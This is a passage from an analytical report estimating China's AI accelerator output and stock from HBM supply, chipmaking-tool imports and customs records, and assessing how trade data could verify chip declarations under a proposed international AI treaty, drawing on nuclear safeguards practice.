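Huawei's 2026 chips show where the whole method breaks down. Epoch AI's estimate for the year breaks down by memory source like this:

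| Model | Chips | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

A perfect count of foreign HBM would therefore cover only 510,000 of the chips, though those 510,000 supply about 44 percent of the computing power because most are 910Cs.

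Customs data for 2026 alone would reveal far less. Only the memory for the 80,000 950DTs built with smuggled HBM would have entered China that year, so even if all of it had been declared correctly, the year's HBM imports would account for about one Ascend chip in twenty.

Epoch AI concludes that the 950PR's memory is probably similar to LPDDR, the low-power kind used in phones. It bases this partly on a purported photograph of the chip, in which the memory modules sit too far from the compute dies to be HBM. The reported speed is also consistent with this, since the 950PR's memory moves data half as fast as the 910C's, though both chips have 128 gigabytes. Huawei hasn't identified the memory's supplier.

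CXMT was already making large amounts of LPDDR in early 2026, when its HBM output was still tiny, so it is the most likely source. CXMT may also have designed a custom product for Huawei. The slower memory suits a chip meant to process a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic per byte of data. Writing the answer depends more on memory speed, and Huawei is reserving its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which it designed for that work.

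If Huawei did import LPDDR for the 950PR, trade data would hardly help estimate how many were made. The 750,000 chips need 96 million gigabytes of memory, about as much as 8 million phones with 12 gigabytes each. China makes so many phones that nobody could tell those imports from ordinary phone memory in the trade figures.

The number of stacks per chip also fell, from eight in the 910C to four in the 950DT. Huawei lists 96- and 144-gigabyte versions of the 950DT with the same memory speed. Epoch AI infers that the smaller version has four shorter stacks, because a 144-gigabyte chip with one broken stack would have 108 gigabytes and a lower speed. An analyst who assumed eight stacks per chip when estimating 950DT output from HBM supply would get half the true number.

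The old stockpile can't easily make up for a shortage of newer memory, because it was mostly 16-gigabyte HBM2E and the 96-gigabyte 950DT needs 24-gigabyte stacks of a faster generation. Adding up all the gigabytes in China would therefore overstate how many of the newest chips Huawei could make.

### HBM production at CXMT and XMC

CXMT, China's leading HBM maker, has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the kind of memory in Nvidia's H200 and B200, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes this as risk production, which means making chips before the manufacturing process is fully ready, and says mass production could follow in 2027.

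Regular production may start sooner, although most of the chips still fail. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, cites an October Reuters report that CXMT planned to begin within two months with a yield of 20 to 30 percent, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix. At 25 percent, CXMT would have to make 2.8 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of working ones. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, sees the decision to go ahead anyway as a sign of China's memory shortage.

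Forecasts of China's total HBM output for 2026 differ widely. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs before packaging losses. Grunewald and Akula expected about 7 million from all Chinese makers. With eight stacks per chip and a 70 percent yield, that would be enough for about 600,000 chips. They write "dies" rather than stacks, but their arithmetic works only for stacks. Both forecasts came before the news about CXMT's low HBM3E yields, though much of the output they covered was older HBM.

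The 240,000 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates would require only about 1.2 million stacks at an 80 percent packaging yield. The estimate is low partly because Epoch AI accounts for production time. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafer starts per month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes a new wafer takes five months to end up in a finished chip, so wafers started after July don't count toward 2026.

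If production rises steadily, CXMT will have started about 86,000 HBM wafers from January through July. An analyst who assumed 30,000 a month for the whole year would count 360,000. According to Epoch AI, treating the forecasts as year-end rates and allowing for the delay together reduce its 2026 estimate for Ascends with Chinese HBM from nearly a million chips to 240,000.

Much less is known about XMC, a smaller chipmaker in Wuhan. The South China Morning Post reported that Huawei was developing HBM with XMC, but Huawei dismissed the report as a "rumour". Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. Even if XMC made twice that amount, Huawei's supply of Chinese HBM would rise by only about 12 percent.

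How CXMT divides its output matters more. Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75 percent of it in 2026, falling to 65 percent in 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers compete for memory. If Huawei got 60 percent instead of 75, the number of 950DTs using Chinese HBM would fall from 240,000 to about 198,000, although the other companies could use the memory Huawei didn't get in their own accelerators.

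## Estimating domestic output from imports of chipmaking tools

The last large imports an analyst can follow are chipmaking tools. They fall under heading 8486 of the Harmonized System, which has five six-digit codes:

| Code | Equipment |
|---|---|
| 8486.10 | Tools for making blank wafers |
| 8486.20 | Tools for making chips on those wafers |
| 8486.30 | Tools for making flat-panel displays |
| 8486.40 | Tools for making photomasks, packaging chips and moving wafers around |
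| 8486.90 | Parts and accessories |

The most useful customs code is 8486.20. It includes lithography machines (also called scanners), which print circuit patterns with light, and the tools that deposit and etch thin layers of material. Chinese customs data are detailed enough for SemiAnalysis to track these three kinds of tool separately. Many inspection tools are classified under a different code, 9031.41.

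Chipmaking machines are easier to track than chips because they are expensive and come from few suppliers. Chinese companies make 7-nanometer chips, including the Ascends, with immersion scanners, which place water between the lens and the wafer to print finer features. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), the Dutch company ASML makes 90 percent of these scanners. It shipped 129 worldwide in 2024, and the institute estimates that Chinese buyers got about 90, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, which means each scanner cost as much as roughly 4,600 to 6,500 H20 chips.

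A few such purchases can show up even in national totals. The Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit* (2023) attributed a surge in all Chinese imports from the Netherlands to ASML's machines. Scanners are also hard to hide from their maker, because they need specialized maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does it on site.

An analyst who looks only at direct shipments could still miss some tools. Patel and colleagues point out that Japan and the Netherlands lack re-export controls like the American ones, so a restricted tool can reach China through another country. A buyer could also import a machine in pieces, but the American Enterprise Institute considers assembling one much harder than buying it whole.

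### Record imports in 2025 and the decline in 2026

China imported a record $51.1 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2025, 4 percent more than in 2024, according to *China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026) by Silverado, an American policy group. The figure comes from official Chinese statistics. Japan and the Netherlands were the largest sources, and lithography was the largest category.

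Not all of that money bought new chipmaking machines. 华侨网's *历史首次，日本五大芯片制造设备制造商对华销售额下降10%* (2026) reports that the industry association SEMI puts China's whole market for chipmaking equipment, including machines made in China, at $49.3 billion in 2025. The research firm MIR estimates that Chinese companies supplied 21 percent of the tools for the main stages of chipmaking. If they had the same share of SEMI's whole market, foreign companies sold China about $39 billion. The other $12 billion of imports could be parts, used machines or display equipment, which an analyst should not count as new production lines.

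China's imports of chipmaking tools fell by 13 percent in the first four months of 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Imports of lithography tools fell by 28 percent and etching tools by 15 percent, while imports of deposition tools rose by 1 percent. In April, lithography imports were at their lowest value since 2019. Most toolmakers were forecasting a drop of about 25 percent in their Chinese business for the year.

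ASML's later results fit that forecast. China made up 33 percent of its sales in 2025, 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and about 14 percent in the second, according to 华侨网 and Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. But the decline may not last. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in October ASML still expected a share of about 20 percent for the year. To reach 20 percent, China's share would have to average more than 23 percent in the second half, if these percentages are comparable and ASML sells about the same amount each quarter. ASML also expects new Chinese factories to support demand in 2027 and beyond.

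### American tools that arrive from Singapore and Malaysia

The country listed in the trade data does not reliably show whose tools China is buying. Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* found that China's direct imports of chipmaking tools from the United States fell by more than 34 percent in 2025, to about $2 billion. Yet the three largest American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 fiscal years. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins* gives $8.53 billion for Applied Materials, $6.21 billion for Lam Research and $4.01 billion for KLA.

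Much of this equipment comes from factories in Southeast Asia. Lam's largest plant is in Malaysia, and Applied Materials and KLA both manufacture in Singapore. In 2025, China imported $5.7 billion of chipmaking equipment from Singapore and $3.4 billion from Malaysia, more than double the 2024 figure for Malaysia.

Even if the three companies made everything in those imports, adding the $2 billion from the United States would bring the total to only $11.1 billion. Some of the remaining $7.7 billion may be service work, which customs does not record as goods. The companies may also ship from other countries, and their fiscal years don't match the calendar year. KLA mainly makes inspection tools, which Nikkei's analysis may have left out if it covered only heading 8486.

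Silverado's figures imply that China imported more than twice as much from the United States as Nikkei found, although both analyses use Chinese customs data. Silverado puts the American share of imports at 9 percent, down from 23 percent in 2016, and 9 percent of $51.1 billion is $4.6 billion.

The most likely reason is that Silverado counted more kinds of goods. Its total is larger than SEMI's figure for the whole market, so it probably includes parts and perhaps inspection tools, both of which American companies sell. Silverado and Nikkei may also define the source country differently. Nikkei says its figures are based on where shipments set out from, so American machines sent from a Singapore warehouse may appear in them as Singaporean, while Silverado may have used the country of origin.

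That difference in method probably can't explain the whole $2.6 billion gap. Silverado ranks Singapore above the United States, so its figure for Singapore must be more than $4.6 billion, which is at most $1.1 billion below Nikkei's. At least $1.5 billion of the gap would have to come from Malaysia or elsewhere.

For an estimate of China's chip output, total tool imports matter more than which countries the tools came from. Recording a machine under Malaysia instead of the United States doesn't change how many machines China has. But an analyst who relied on American export data would miss most of the American tools.

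### From scanners to wafers

The next step is to work out how many wafers the machines can process. Scanners are the natural place to start because every wafer passes through them many times:

wafer starts per year = scanners × exposures per scanner ÷ exposures per wafer

The American Enterprise Institute provides numbers for all three inputs. The usual ASML model handles at least 275 wafers an hour, or 2.4 million exposures a year if it never stops. A 7-nanometer chip needs more than 80 lithography steps. Without ASML's most advanced machines, which the Netherlands doesn't let it sell to China, a factory has to do about a dozen of those steps two to four times each. That makes roughly 92 to 116 exposures per wafer.

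The 90 scanners from 2024 could therefore process about 1.9 to 2.3 million wafers a year. The institute's figure of "several million" is a little high unless other machines handle many of the easier steps.

SMIC needs far fewer scanners than that for its advanced chips. Patel and colleagues put its capacity for chips of 7 nanometers and below at 45,000 wafer starts per month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At 45,000 a month, SMIC would need 21 to 26 scanners running nonstop, or about 41 to 52 running half the time. Chinese companies bought nearly twice that many in 2024.

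The rest are available for memory and older kinds of chips. Silverado attributes the record imports to China's expansion of older-generation chip production, not to accelerator production. An analyst who assumed every new scanner would make 7-nanometer chips would overestimate China's advanced capacity several times over.

Customs data also can't establish how much advanced capacity SMIC has. TrendForce, citing a Nikkei report from early 2026, puts China's advanced output at fewer than 20,000 wafers a month, less than half the SemiAnalysis figure for SMIC alone. Both figures could be right if SMIC's new lines were not yet running at full capacity. The Nikkei report also gives a target of 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years.

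SMIC will not be the only producer. Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* reports that Hua Hong, SMIC's smaller rival, aims to process several thousand 7nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. Huawei is also building factories, and Patel and colleagues cite reports that these could together produce more than SMIC.

### From wafers to accelerators

The rest of the calculation is a chain of multiplications:

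accelerators = wafer starts × dies per wafer × die yield × share of wafers used for accelerators ÷ dies per accelerator

Die yield is the share of dies that work. The formula leaves out packaging losses, which would lower the result by about another fifth.

A wafer 300 millimeters across has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters, or about 106 times the 665-square-millimeter area of an Ascend 910C die. Only about 80 of these dies fit, because the wafer is round and the dies are rectangular. The newer Ascend 950's dies are 400 square millimeters each, so about 140 fit.

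Large dies also fail more often. Epoch AI explains that if defects are spread evenly over a wafer, yield falls exponentially as the area of the die increases:

die yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

Tom's Hardware reports that SemiAnalysis put the defect density of SMIC's 7-nanometer process at about 0.14, presumably in defects per square centimeter, the usual unit. That is around twice TSMC's density. The table uses the 0.14 figure, which may be out of date.

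| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each die | 665 square millimeters | 400 square millimeters |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 140 |
| Die yield | 39 percent | 57 percent |
| Working dies per wafer | 32 | 80 |
| Accelerators per wafer, at two dies each | 16 | 40 |

Huawei can therefore get two and a half times as many 950s as 910Cs from a wafer. Each 950 is less powerful than a 910C, so by Epoch AI's ratings, a wafer of 950s provides only about 60 percent more computing power.

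Other yield estimates are much lower. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* discusses a claim that only 20 percent of Ascend 910Bs worked, which would halve the number of working 665-square-millimeter dies to 16 per wafer. The article questions the claim because making the chips would then be financially unreasonable. Huawei might have accepted the cost anyway, since it can't legally buy the dies from TSMC.

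By these numbers, 20,000 wafers have room for 1.6 million Ascend 910C dies, of which about 630,000 would work. The same number of wafers would yield about 1.6 million working dies of the smaller 950. Both estimates are lower than Patel and colleagues suggest when they write that Huawei would need at most 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month "to produce millions of Ascend die per month".

They almost certainly meant millions per year. At 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC could make about 7.6 million working 910C dies a year. They also write that SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year if it made only Ascends, and 45,000 wafers a month would give about 17 million. An analyst who took the original wording literally would overestimate Huawei's output 12-fold.

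The next table shows how many accelerators SMIC could make in a year if it used all of its advanced wafers for one model.

| Wafer starts per month | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.8 million | 9.6 million |
| 45,000 | 8.5 million | 21.6 million |
| 60,000 | 11.4 million | 28.8 million |
| 80,000 | 15.1 million | 38.4 million |

These upper limits are far above any estimate of what Huawei makes. Allowing for packaging losses, the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take about 5,600 wafers a month, or one-eighth of a capacity of 45,000. HBM is the tighter limit, so dies from additional wafers might have no memory to go with them.

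Nobody outside the companies can see how SMIC divides its wafers between AI accelerators and other products. The main competing use is phone processors. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) found in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* that Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip uses the newest version of SMIC's 7-nanometer process. Cambricon's accelerators also use SMIC wafers. If Huawei made fewer phones, its accelerator output could rise without SMIC importing more tools.

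Defect density is just as hard to observe. The table below holds capacity at 45,000 wafer starts per month and shows how many Ascend 950s SMIC could make in a year, before packaging losses.

| Share of wafers used for Ascends | 0.28 defects | 0.14 defects | 0.07 defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.6 million | 1.1 million | 1.4 million |
| 20 percent | 2.5 million | 4.3 million | 5.7 million |
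| 50 percent | 6.2 million | 10.8 million | 14.3 million |

The highest result is 23 times the lowest, even though the number of tools is the same in every cell. Perfect import records would help with only the first number in the chain. An analyst could use them to rule out a claim that China made 50 million Ascends in a year, but not a claim that it made 5 million.

### Stockpiled tools and the delay before they produce chips

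SemiAnalysis says tool imports can come 6 to 18 months before production, because of lead times and installation. If dies then take five months to end up in finished accelerators, as Epoch AI assumes for memory, the total delay is 11 to 23 months. A scanner that reached China in December 2025 would first contribute to finished accelerators between November 2026 and November 2027. Most of the effect of 2025's record imports is still to come, and the decline in imports in early 2026 should not reduce output until 2027 or later.

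Stockpiling can make the delay much longer. American controls on chipmaking tools began in October 2022, but the Netherlands didn't extend its own controls on immersion scanners until September 2024. Chinese companies used the time in between to buy tools in advance. Patel and colleagues say that the memory maker CXMT also stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected American restrictions that never came.

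China has an estimated 343 immersion scanners, including 270 from ASML that can make 7-nanometer chips, according to *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026). *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) attributes the estimate to the Centre for Technology & Statecraft and adds that up to 90 scanners a year may have arrived. At that rate, 343 scanners would be almost four years of purchases.

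Many of the 343 machines are probably already in use. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that China has "several hundred" such machines in total, so these are more likely to be the fleet itself than a reserve in storage. Even running half the time, the 270 ASML scanners could process about 230,000 to 290,000 advanced wafers a month, at least five times SMIC's estimated capacity at the end of 2025.

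*China hortet ASML-Technik* (Gerke, 2026) reports that the stockpiled machines should be enough for several years of expansion. If so, China could stop importing scanners and still increase its output of accelerators. An analyst who saw imports drop to zero might wrongly conclude that production was about to stop growing.

The number of working machines can also fall without any exports. A chip industry executive told Nikkei that Chinese companies take consumable parts from one machine to repair others. A count of past imports would still include the machine that lost its parts.

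### Following tools to a province

Chinese trade data by province can narrow down where new capacity is going. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) found that tool imports are increasingly concentrated in Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing, and linked this to new factories and advanced processes. The provincial figures are more informative than the national total because a scanner in a province with no advanced logic factory is unlikely to be used for Ascend dies.

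But different kinds of factory often share a province. CXMT's main site is in Hefei, in Anhui province, and Patel and colleagues report that it is also expanding in Shanghai and Beijing. A rise in Shanghai's imports could therefore mean more processors, more memory or more ordinary chips.

Even the exact address a tool is shipped to may not show which chips it helps make. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes two neighboring factory buildings connected by a bridge that carries wafers between them. One makes advanced chips and is under American sanctions. The other officially makes older chips and can import tools that also work for advanced ones. A truthful customs declaration could name the second building as the user of a machine that helps process wafers from the first.

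Toolmakers' sales records are better evidence of who bought the machines. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, used company data that separated sales to restricted Chinese customers from other sales. It found that most of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024 came from state-owned companies. The records still don't show which chips each customer made.

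### The growing share of Chinese-made tools

Chinese factories are replacing imported tools with domestic ones, just as Chinese data centers are doing with accelerators. MIR puts the Chinese-made share of tools for the main stages of chipmaking at 21 percent by value, up from 10 percent in 2021. For packaging and other later stages, the share rose from 19 to 36 percent.

The share of Chinese-made tools is higher when counted in machines than in sales. 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, cites the Chinese research firm JiWei, which puts the share at about 23 percent of sales but 35 percent of installed tools. If both figures covered the same machines, the average foreign tool would cost about 1.8 times as much as a Chinese one. Dollar figures may therefore understate how much production capacity comes from Chinese tools.

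This makes falling imports hard to interpret. If Chinese toolmakers' share of sales in China had risen from 23 percent in early 2025 to 33 percent a year later, the country's total spending on tools would have stayed the same despite the 13 percent fall in imports. So large a rise in one year would be surprising, but a smaller one could still offset part of the fall. Tom's Hardware reports that the government unofficially requires chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies.

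Analysts can estimate sales of Chinese-made tools, which import data leave out, from company accounts, much as they use Nvidia's revenue to count its chips. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, had revenue of 27.14 billion yuan (about $4 billion) in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 6.05 billion yuan in all of 2020. AMEC, which makes etching tools, had revenue of 12.4 billion yuan (about $1.8 billion) in 2025. Adding these figures to imports gives a better estimate of spending on tools, but because Chinese suppliers compete on price, the same revenue may represent more machines each year.

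Chinese tools can also contain imported parts. Kevin Kurland, a former US Commerce Department official, told Nikkei that European and Japanese companies can often supply parts that American rules keep from Chinese toolmakers. A Chinese-made tool might then appear in customs data only as a few components under 8486.90, which also covers spare parts for foreign machines.

Imports remain most informative for lithography. Chinese companies have about an 18 percent share of it, according to Tom's Hardware, but they have only just begun mass-producing immersion scanners, as Potkin reported in July 2026 in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. RANE's *China mass production of immersion DUV lithography machines begins* (2026), citing The Information, gives planned shipments of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, to SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong.

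Chinese companies bought roughly 90 immersion scanners from ASML in 2024. Five machines are about 6 percent of that number, and 20 are about 22 percent. Import records should therefore still cover most of China's immersion scanners in 2027, even if they cover a shrinking share of its other tools.

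## Checking a government's declared chip total against trade records

Under a treaty that limits AI chips, inspectors would start with the total the government declared. They could use trade records to show that this total is too low, but not to show that it is complete.

Suppose a country buys 60,000 accelerators directly from Taiwan, receives 20,000 smuggled through Malaysia and makes 50,000 itself, for a true total of 130,000. If its government declares 40,000, Taiwan's export figures show that this is too low. But a declaration of 70,000 would be consistent with those figures, even though it leaves out 60,000 chips.

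A government whose declaration conflicts with the lower figure could still say that it re-exported or scrapped the other 20,000 chips. Chips that were openly re-exported should appear in another country's import records, but scrapping usually leaves no trade record. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would count broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. That rule can't verify a claim that chips were scrapped before the treaty.

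A government might also declare more chips than it has, to leave room for secret additions later. Trade records are little help in detecting this, because the government can attribute any chips beyond recorded imports to its own factories. Inspectors can instead check the declared total by asking to see the chips.

### What a government can hide in its own statistics

*Understanding nuclear trade*, a paper by Versino, Cojazzi and Contini from the European Commission's research service, points out that each government decides which customs data to release. A government can stop publishing a series, merge detailed codes into a broad one or declare figures confidential. Confidentiality isn't always suspicious. The European Union and several other countries treat statistics as confidential when they would reveal details such as the value of a single shipment, so a month with one large server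 purchase could disappear from the published figures.

A government can also alter its trade figures, but its trading partners' records limit how much it can hide. If China recorded $1 billion of Taiwanese AI servers (about 29,000 GPUs, at $34,000 per GPU) under an unrelated customs code, Taiwan would still report them under the code for computers. Both governments would have to change their records to hide them.

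Trading partners' records also cover the inputs to domestic chips. South Korea records memory exports, and the Netherlands and Japan record exports of chipmaking tools. But no foreign government records how many accelerators leave a Chinese factory, so that number is much easier to falsify.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) classify customs analysis as a method governments can use without the suspected country's permission. They suggest looking for a surge in imports far beyond what the country's declared data centers need. They add that a country could defeat the method by making chips locally or using older ones.

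### What verification researchers propose

Scher and Thiergart propose a central registry of who owns each AI chip and where it is. Governments would report their data centers, and inspectors would check that a random sample of the registered chips was in them. For new chips, companies would keep a chain of custody, a record of every transfer and storage of components.

The draft treaty covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to submit a register of these chips with their locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. They would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors could use the serial numbers to tell two servers from one server shipped twice, which they cannot do from customs forms.

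Scher and colleagues propose checking the register against several years of sales records collected from chip designers and server makers, including Huawei. Foreign inspectors could spot-check samples instead of reading all the records. Scher and colleagues argue that even a secret government project has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

This argument works well for Nvidia chips, because companies outside China hold many of the sales records. It is much weaker for Huawei's Ascend chips, because no foreign seller would have a copy if the Chinese government told Huawei to delete a sales record.

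Sales records also don't show where chips go after they are resold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates document checks as having low effectiveness because traders can forge papers and hide behind obscure corporate structures. It rates on-site inspections as highly effective, but inspectors need a reliable list of the chips that should be there. American export filings don't provide one because they show everything shipped to a customer over time, not what the customer has now.

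The table compares how the main proposals work for imported and domestic chips.

| Proposal | Imported chips | Chips made at home |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records and spot checks | Foreign sellers have copies | Only domestic companies may have them |
| Export reports | The seller's government can file them | There is no export to report |
| Chain of custody | Can start at a foreign factory | Must start at a domestic factory |
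| Inspection of declared data centers | Works | Works |
| Inspection of chip factories | Must take place abroad | Works if inspectors get access |
| Monitoring of HBM | Must take place abroad | Works only if it includes domestic memory makers |

Data center inspections work for both kinds of chip, but only at sites the inspectors know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore treats the search for hidden data centers as a separate task. Three of its six proposed verification layers depend on people rather than hardware: whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence.

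The draft treaty's strongest provision for domestic chips requires a factory to stop making AI chips if inspectors can't monitor it. Inspectors wouldn't have to prove that the factory had hidden any output. Monitoring would start when the factory makes the dies and would also cover HBM, testing, packaging and assembly. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because so few companies make the important parts, though they acknowledge that China is developing its own supply chain. That exception is now large, since Chinese companies supplied about three-fifths of the accelerators shipped in China in early 2026.

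Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could set an upper limit on a factory's output based on its floor area or number of lithography machines. For Huawei, that limit would be far too high to be useful. SMIC's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 was enough for 8.5 million Ascend 910Cs a year, about ten times the number of Ascends Huawei made in 2025. Inspectors would do better to count finished chips at the packaging plants, which would include Ascends with TSMC dies that an inspection of SMIC would miss.

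### How nuclear inspectors use trade records

The closest precedent comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) is the template for Additional Protocols, which give the agency more information and access than its basic inspection agreements do.

A country with an Additional Protocol reports every export of certain nuclear equipment and materials to the International Atomic Energy Agency within 60 days of the end of each quarter. The reports include the quantity and where the buyer intends to use the items. The agency can then ask the importing country to confirm what the exporting country reported, as Latvia's protocol, published in the official gazette Latvijas Vēstnesis, makes clear.

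These reports work like mirror statistics, but they name specific products and places. For AI chips, Taiwan might report sending 1,000 servers to a particular data center in Malaysia, and Malaysia would confirm that they had arrived. If the servers later went to China, Malaysia would have to report another export.

The protocol also covers domestic production. Governments must describe the scale of operations at each site that carries out certain activities, including the manufacture of sensitive equipment. If the agency questions whether a declaration is correct and complete, it can ask to visit the site and examine production and shipping records. It normally gives at least 24 hours' notice and lets the government explain first. A government that can't provide access must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency in other ways.

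Trade statistics help the agency decide what to ask about. Matching them to nuclear equipment is as hard as matching them to accelerators, because one item can fall under several codes and each code covers many items. For example, certain pressure sensors can be used in uranium enrichment, but they share HS 9026.20 with ordinary gauges. The sensors cost about $1,000, so Versino and colleagues kept only monthly trade entries with an average price of $800 to $1,200. Those entries might still be for other instruments, but they give analysts a short list to investigate. A jump in average prices can point to AI servers in much the same way.

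The *Nuclear Trade Atlas*, a series of maps and charts of trade in nuclear-related goods, deals with broad codes by estimating two probabilities. *Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016-2020* combines them to rank codes, which amounts to:

nuclear relevance = chance that the goods are a controlled item × chance that the item is for nuclear use

For AI chips the second probability would be close to 1, since data center accelerators have few other uses. The first would still vary greatly between codes. Inspectors could use the ranking to decide where to look, but not to work out how many chips a country has. The Joint Research Centre's *Commodity and country-based views* explains that the atlas uses United Nations trade data, which lack Taiwan's own reports. An atlas of AI chips would have to add those reports.

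In *The use of trade statistics to map States' nuclear related industrial capabilities*, Versino, Marinova and colleagues (2018) also look for signs of what a country can make. One of their measures is the Revealed Comparative Advantage Index, which divides a product's share of a country's exports by its share of world exports. A result above 1 suggests that the country is a strong producer. The index would not reveal Huawei's output of Ascend chips, because Huawei sells nearly all of them in China.

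Nuclear inspectors have some advantages that chip inspectors would lack. They can test environmental samples for traces of undeclared nuclear material, whereas Scher and Thiergart note that AI chips are hard to distinguish from other computers at a distance. One suspicious shipment may also lead nuclear inspectors to a secret program, but finding a single smuggled server would barely help chip inspectors determine whether China had 1 million accelerators or 2 million.

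The IAEA's model also lets nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, choose which of its measures to accept, but a treaty on AI chips would need its strictest checks in those two countries.

### A combined estimate for China

The table gives ChinaTalk's estimates of the computing power inside China around the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents. The low and high figures mark the ends of 90 percent ranges.

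| Source | Median | Low | High | Median minus low | High minus median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 | 570,000 | 65,000 | 110,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 | 1,345,000 | 258,000 | 893,000 |
| Domestic output | 904,000 | 560,000 | 1,100,000 | 344,000 | 196,000 |

The medians add up to about 1.82 million. Adding up the low figures gives 1.15 million and adding up the high ones gives 3.02 million, but this range is too wide, because all three estimates are unlikely to be far off in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, a reasonable approximation is to square the distances from the medians, add them and take the square root. In thousands of H100-equivalents:

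low end = 1,816 − √(65² + 258² + 344²) = 1,381

high end = 1,816 + √(110² + 893² + 196²) = 2,737

China therefore had roughly 1.4 to 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Using Epoch AI's median of 660,000 for smuggled chips would raise the central estimate to about 2.02 million.

Smuggling contributes most of the overall uncertainty about China's chip total, and nearly all of it at the high end. At the low end, domestic output matters more. Inspectors need a firm minimum to prove that a declaration is too low, so better evidence about Chinese factories would help most with that. They need better evidence about smuggling to set an upper limit on how many chips China could be hiding.

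### Testing a declaration

Suppose China declares 1.2 million H100-equivalents, made up of 450,000 from lawful imports, 750,000 from domestic output and none from smuggling. The lawful import and domestic figures are within their estimated ranges, but the zero for smuggling is not, and the total is about 180,000 below the low end of the combined range.

That would justify questions, but it wouldn't prove the declaration false. The estimate of smuggling relies heavily on unproven allegations and guesses about undetected cases. The guilty pleas in the Hao Global case cover a scheme that brought only 1,776 chips into China, by Epoch AI's count. An inspector relying only on the estimate of lawful imports could reject a declaration below 395,000, less than a third of what China has declared in this example.

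China could also reply that some chips had failed, since ChinaTalk's estimate doesn't subtract failures. Failures would have to remove about 13 percent of the computing power to bring the low end of the estimate down to 1.2 million. That would be a high failure rate, because most of the chips date from 2024 and 2025.

A Chinese official has given an actual total, though not under a treaty. According to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which a reader cited in a comment on ChinaTalk's article, the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second. An H100 can do about 1.98 petaflops with 8-bit numbers and half that with 16-bit numbers, so the official total equals about 800,000 H100s if it counts 8-bit operations, or 1.6 million if it counts 16-bit ones. The first figure would be far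 below the estimated range and the second would be inside it, so a treaty would have to specify which kind of operation to count.

China could pass the test by declaring 1.6 million H100-equivalents, even if it really had 2.7 million and was hiding 1.1 million. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) says inspectors should aim to verify that "not many" advanced chips are in use at undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit for a training run in 1.2 days. Those 10,000 chips would be less than 1 percent of the declared total, so a trade-based estimate would have to be about a hundred times more precise to detect them.

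### How much better records would help

The next table shows how the combined range would change if inspectors learned one of the three figures exactly and it matched ChinaTalk's median.

| What inspectors learn | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1.38 million | 2.74 million |
| Lawful imports | 1.39 million | 2.73 million |
| Domestic output | 1.55 million | 2.72 million |
| Smuggled chips | 1.47 million | 2.04 million |

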